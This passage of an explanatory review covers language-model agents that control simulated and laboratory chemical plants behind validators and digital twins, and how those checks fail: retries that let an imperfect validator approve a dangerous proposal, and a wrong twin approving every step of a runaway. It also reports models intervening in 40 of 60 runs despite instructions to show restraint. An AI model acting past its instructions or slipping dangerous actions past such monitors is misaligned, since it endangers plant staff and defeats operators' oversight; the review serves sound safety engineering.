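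A longer simulation might have caught this case, but forecasts for a real plant become less reliable the further ahead they extend. Alhazmi recommends checking sequences of actions and comparing the plant's response to earlier actions with the simulation's predictions. If the two diverge, control should pass to a fixed safe procedure or an operator.

The validator also let through many unnecessary actions. In 60 runs the right decision was to leave the plant alone, but the models intervened in 40 of them. They had been instructed to show restraint and had an exact forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. Only one of the 40 interventions caused a shutdown. A stricter validator could block any action when the forecast is already acceptable. However, in a small pilot with one model and four scenarios, a cautious version of that rule cut the share of time that the plant ran without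 handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%.

A good record with a validator does not show that the validator was responsible. The main model, Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort, avoided a shutdown in all 39 of its runs. It did so again when Alhazmi removed the validator, whose simulation had rejected no proposals in 468 decisions. The plant's conventional controllers, with all their advanced functions switched on, also completed all 39 runs and made about 12% more product. The controllers had an advantage because engineers had tuned them for this plant.

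In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A validator simulated 30 minutes of operation under each target and checked the results against nine limits. If a target failed, the column kept the last approved one. The validator intervened too often, mostly because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, which accounted for 534 of its 590 interventions in 250 runs. If a product must be at least 99% pure and the target is also 99%, the smallest dip counts as a violation, so even a sensible proposal can fail. The remedy is to set the target and the limit together, with a margin between them.

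The validator corrected 318 harmful proposals. In one type of failure, the agent stopped aiming for the required purity. The validator kept the resulting error small but could not return the agent to that target. Adding one line to the prompt reduced this failure from six runs in ten to none. Even with such fixes, Rosenthal recommends conventional control for routine work. When the feed changed, the agent's total error was about ten times that of model predictive control, a standard method that plans its moves with a mathematical model of the process.

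### Retrying takes time

Rejection and retry is itself a feedback loop, because each rejection changes the text from which the model makes its next proposal. Retrying works well if a model's errors are random. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4o mini passed validation at the first attempt in four runs out of ten. If every later attempt had also had a 40% chance, five retries would have rescued about 92% of the remaining runs:

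1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

They rescued none of the six. *From Detection to Action* concludes that feedback can correct a slip but not a basic misunderstanding of the fault. The model kept proposing the kind of action that could not work, like the general-purpose agents that repeated a failed step. The tutorial suggests capping retries by how often the same kind of rejection recurs, rather than by the number of attempts. It also recommends telling the model which limit its proposal broke, by how much and with which piece of equipment.

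Retries also give an imperfect validator more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a validator wrongly approves 2% of dangerous proposals. If an agent makes six different dangerous proposals and the validator's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. A run of rejections is therefore a reason to call a person before the agent reaches its retry limit.

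The plant keeps changing while the model retries. On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, although each was meant to cover only 30 seconds. On the digital twin, which paused while the model worked, the average was 12 seconds. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the difference mainly to the retries. The heaters stayed on during each retry, so the new readings no longer matched the expected values. The mismatch led to more retries, which gave the temperatures more time to change.

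In the June 2026 trials, a run took between 31 and 54 seconds on average, depending on the fault and the model. That is quick enough for a slow fault but not for a fast one, such as the open gas bypass. The June paper acknowledges that these delays make its approach unsuitable for processes that need an immediate response. The tutorial proposes leaving fast control to conventional controllers and, where time is short, running the language model on site instead of in the cloud.

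### When the twin is wrong

A validator that relies on a wrong simulation can approve every step of a runaway. Suppose engineers built the digital twin of a heat exchanger for ordinary oil, but the plant then receives waxy oil. The oil leaves at 63 °C, and the agent proposes opening the water valve from 45% to 50%. In the twin, more water always means cooler oil, so it predicts 61 °C and the validator approves. The real tubes collect more wax, and the reading rises to 64 °C. The agent proposes 55%, the twin again predicts cooler oil, and the validator approves.

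The agent and the twin share the same false assumption, so the approvals are not independent confirmation. Comparing the twin's prediction of 61 °C with the thermometer's reading of 64 °C would expose the error, and a monitor could block further moves in the same direction after the second such miss. The tutorial recommends this kind of monitoring for actions that unfold slowly.

The experiments provide little evidence of how often a twin would be wrong in practice, because most of them left out the difference between twin and plant. The table shows how this difference was treated in each experiment and how long decisions take.

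| Study | How the twin related to the plant | How the study treated delay | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) | A separate model of real heaters | Measured it on the heaters | Laboratory rig and simulation |
| *From Detection to Action* | Assumed to represent the plant well | Measured it | Simulation |
| Rosenthal | A copy of the simulated plant | Made a decision every five minutes | Simulation |
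| Alhazmi | An exact copy that also knew the active disturbances | Added a fixed three minutes | Simulation |
| Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) | An exact copy | Stopped the plant's clock during each decision | Simulation |

An exact simulation is a reasonable choice for some questions. Alhazmi used one so that any failure would have to come from the model or the validator's design, not from a bad forecast. But the resulting success rates are closer to a best case. In Alhazmi's small pilot, replacing the exact simulation with one that left out the disturbances cut the share of time without a handover to an operator from 100% to about 85%.

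*From Detection to Action* states that its digital twin can check actions only against faults that somebody has already modelled. The paper proposes wider safety margins and regular recalibration for real plants but does not test them. Xia's (2026) Stuttgart doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, likewise finds that such systems depend on precise digital descriptions of the plant and still need people when safety is at stake. This fits the official advice against letting language models make safety decisions.

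According to the tutorial, building those descriptions also takes the most effort in putting the design into practice. Engineers have to collect a plant's diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits, and people must review the information that software extracts from them. The work continues after installation because a supplier can change a model without notice. The tutorial advises plants to record the model's version with every decision and replay a set of recorded faults after each update. The same replay would be useful after a change to the plant, when the twin is the part most likely to be out of date.
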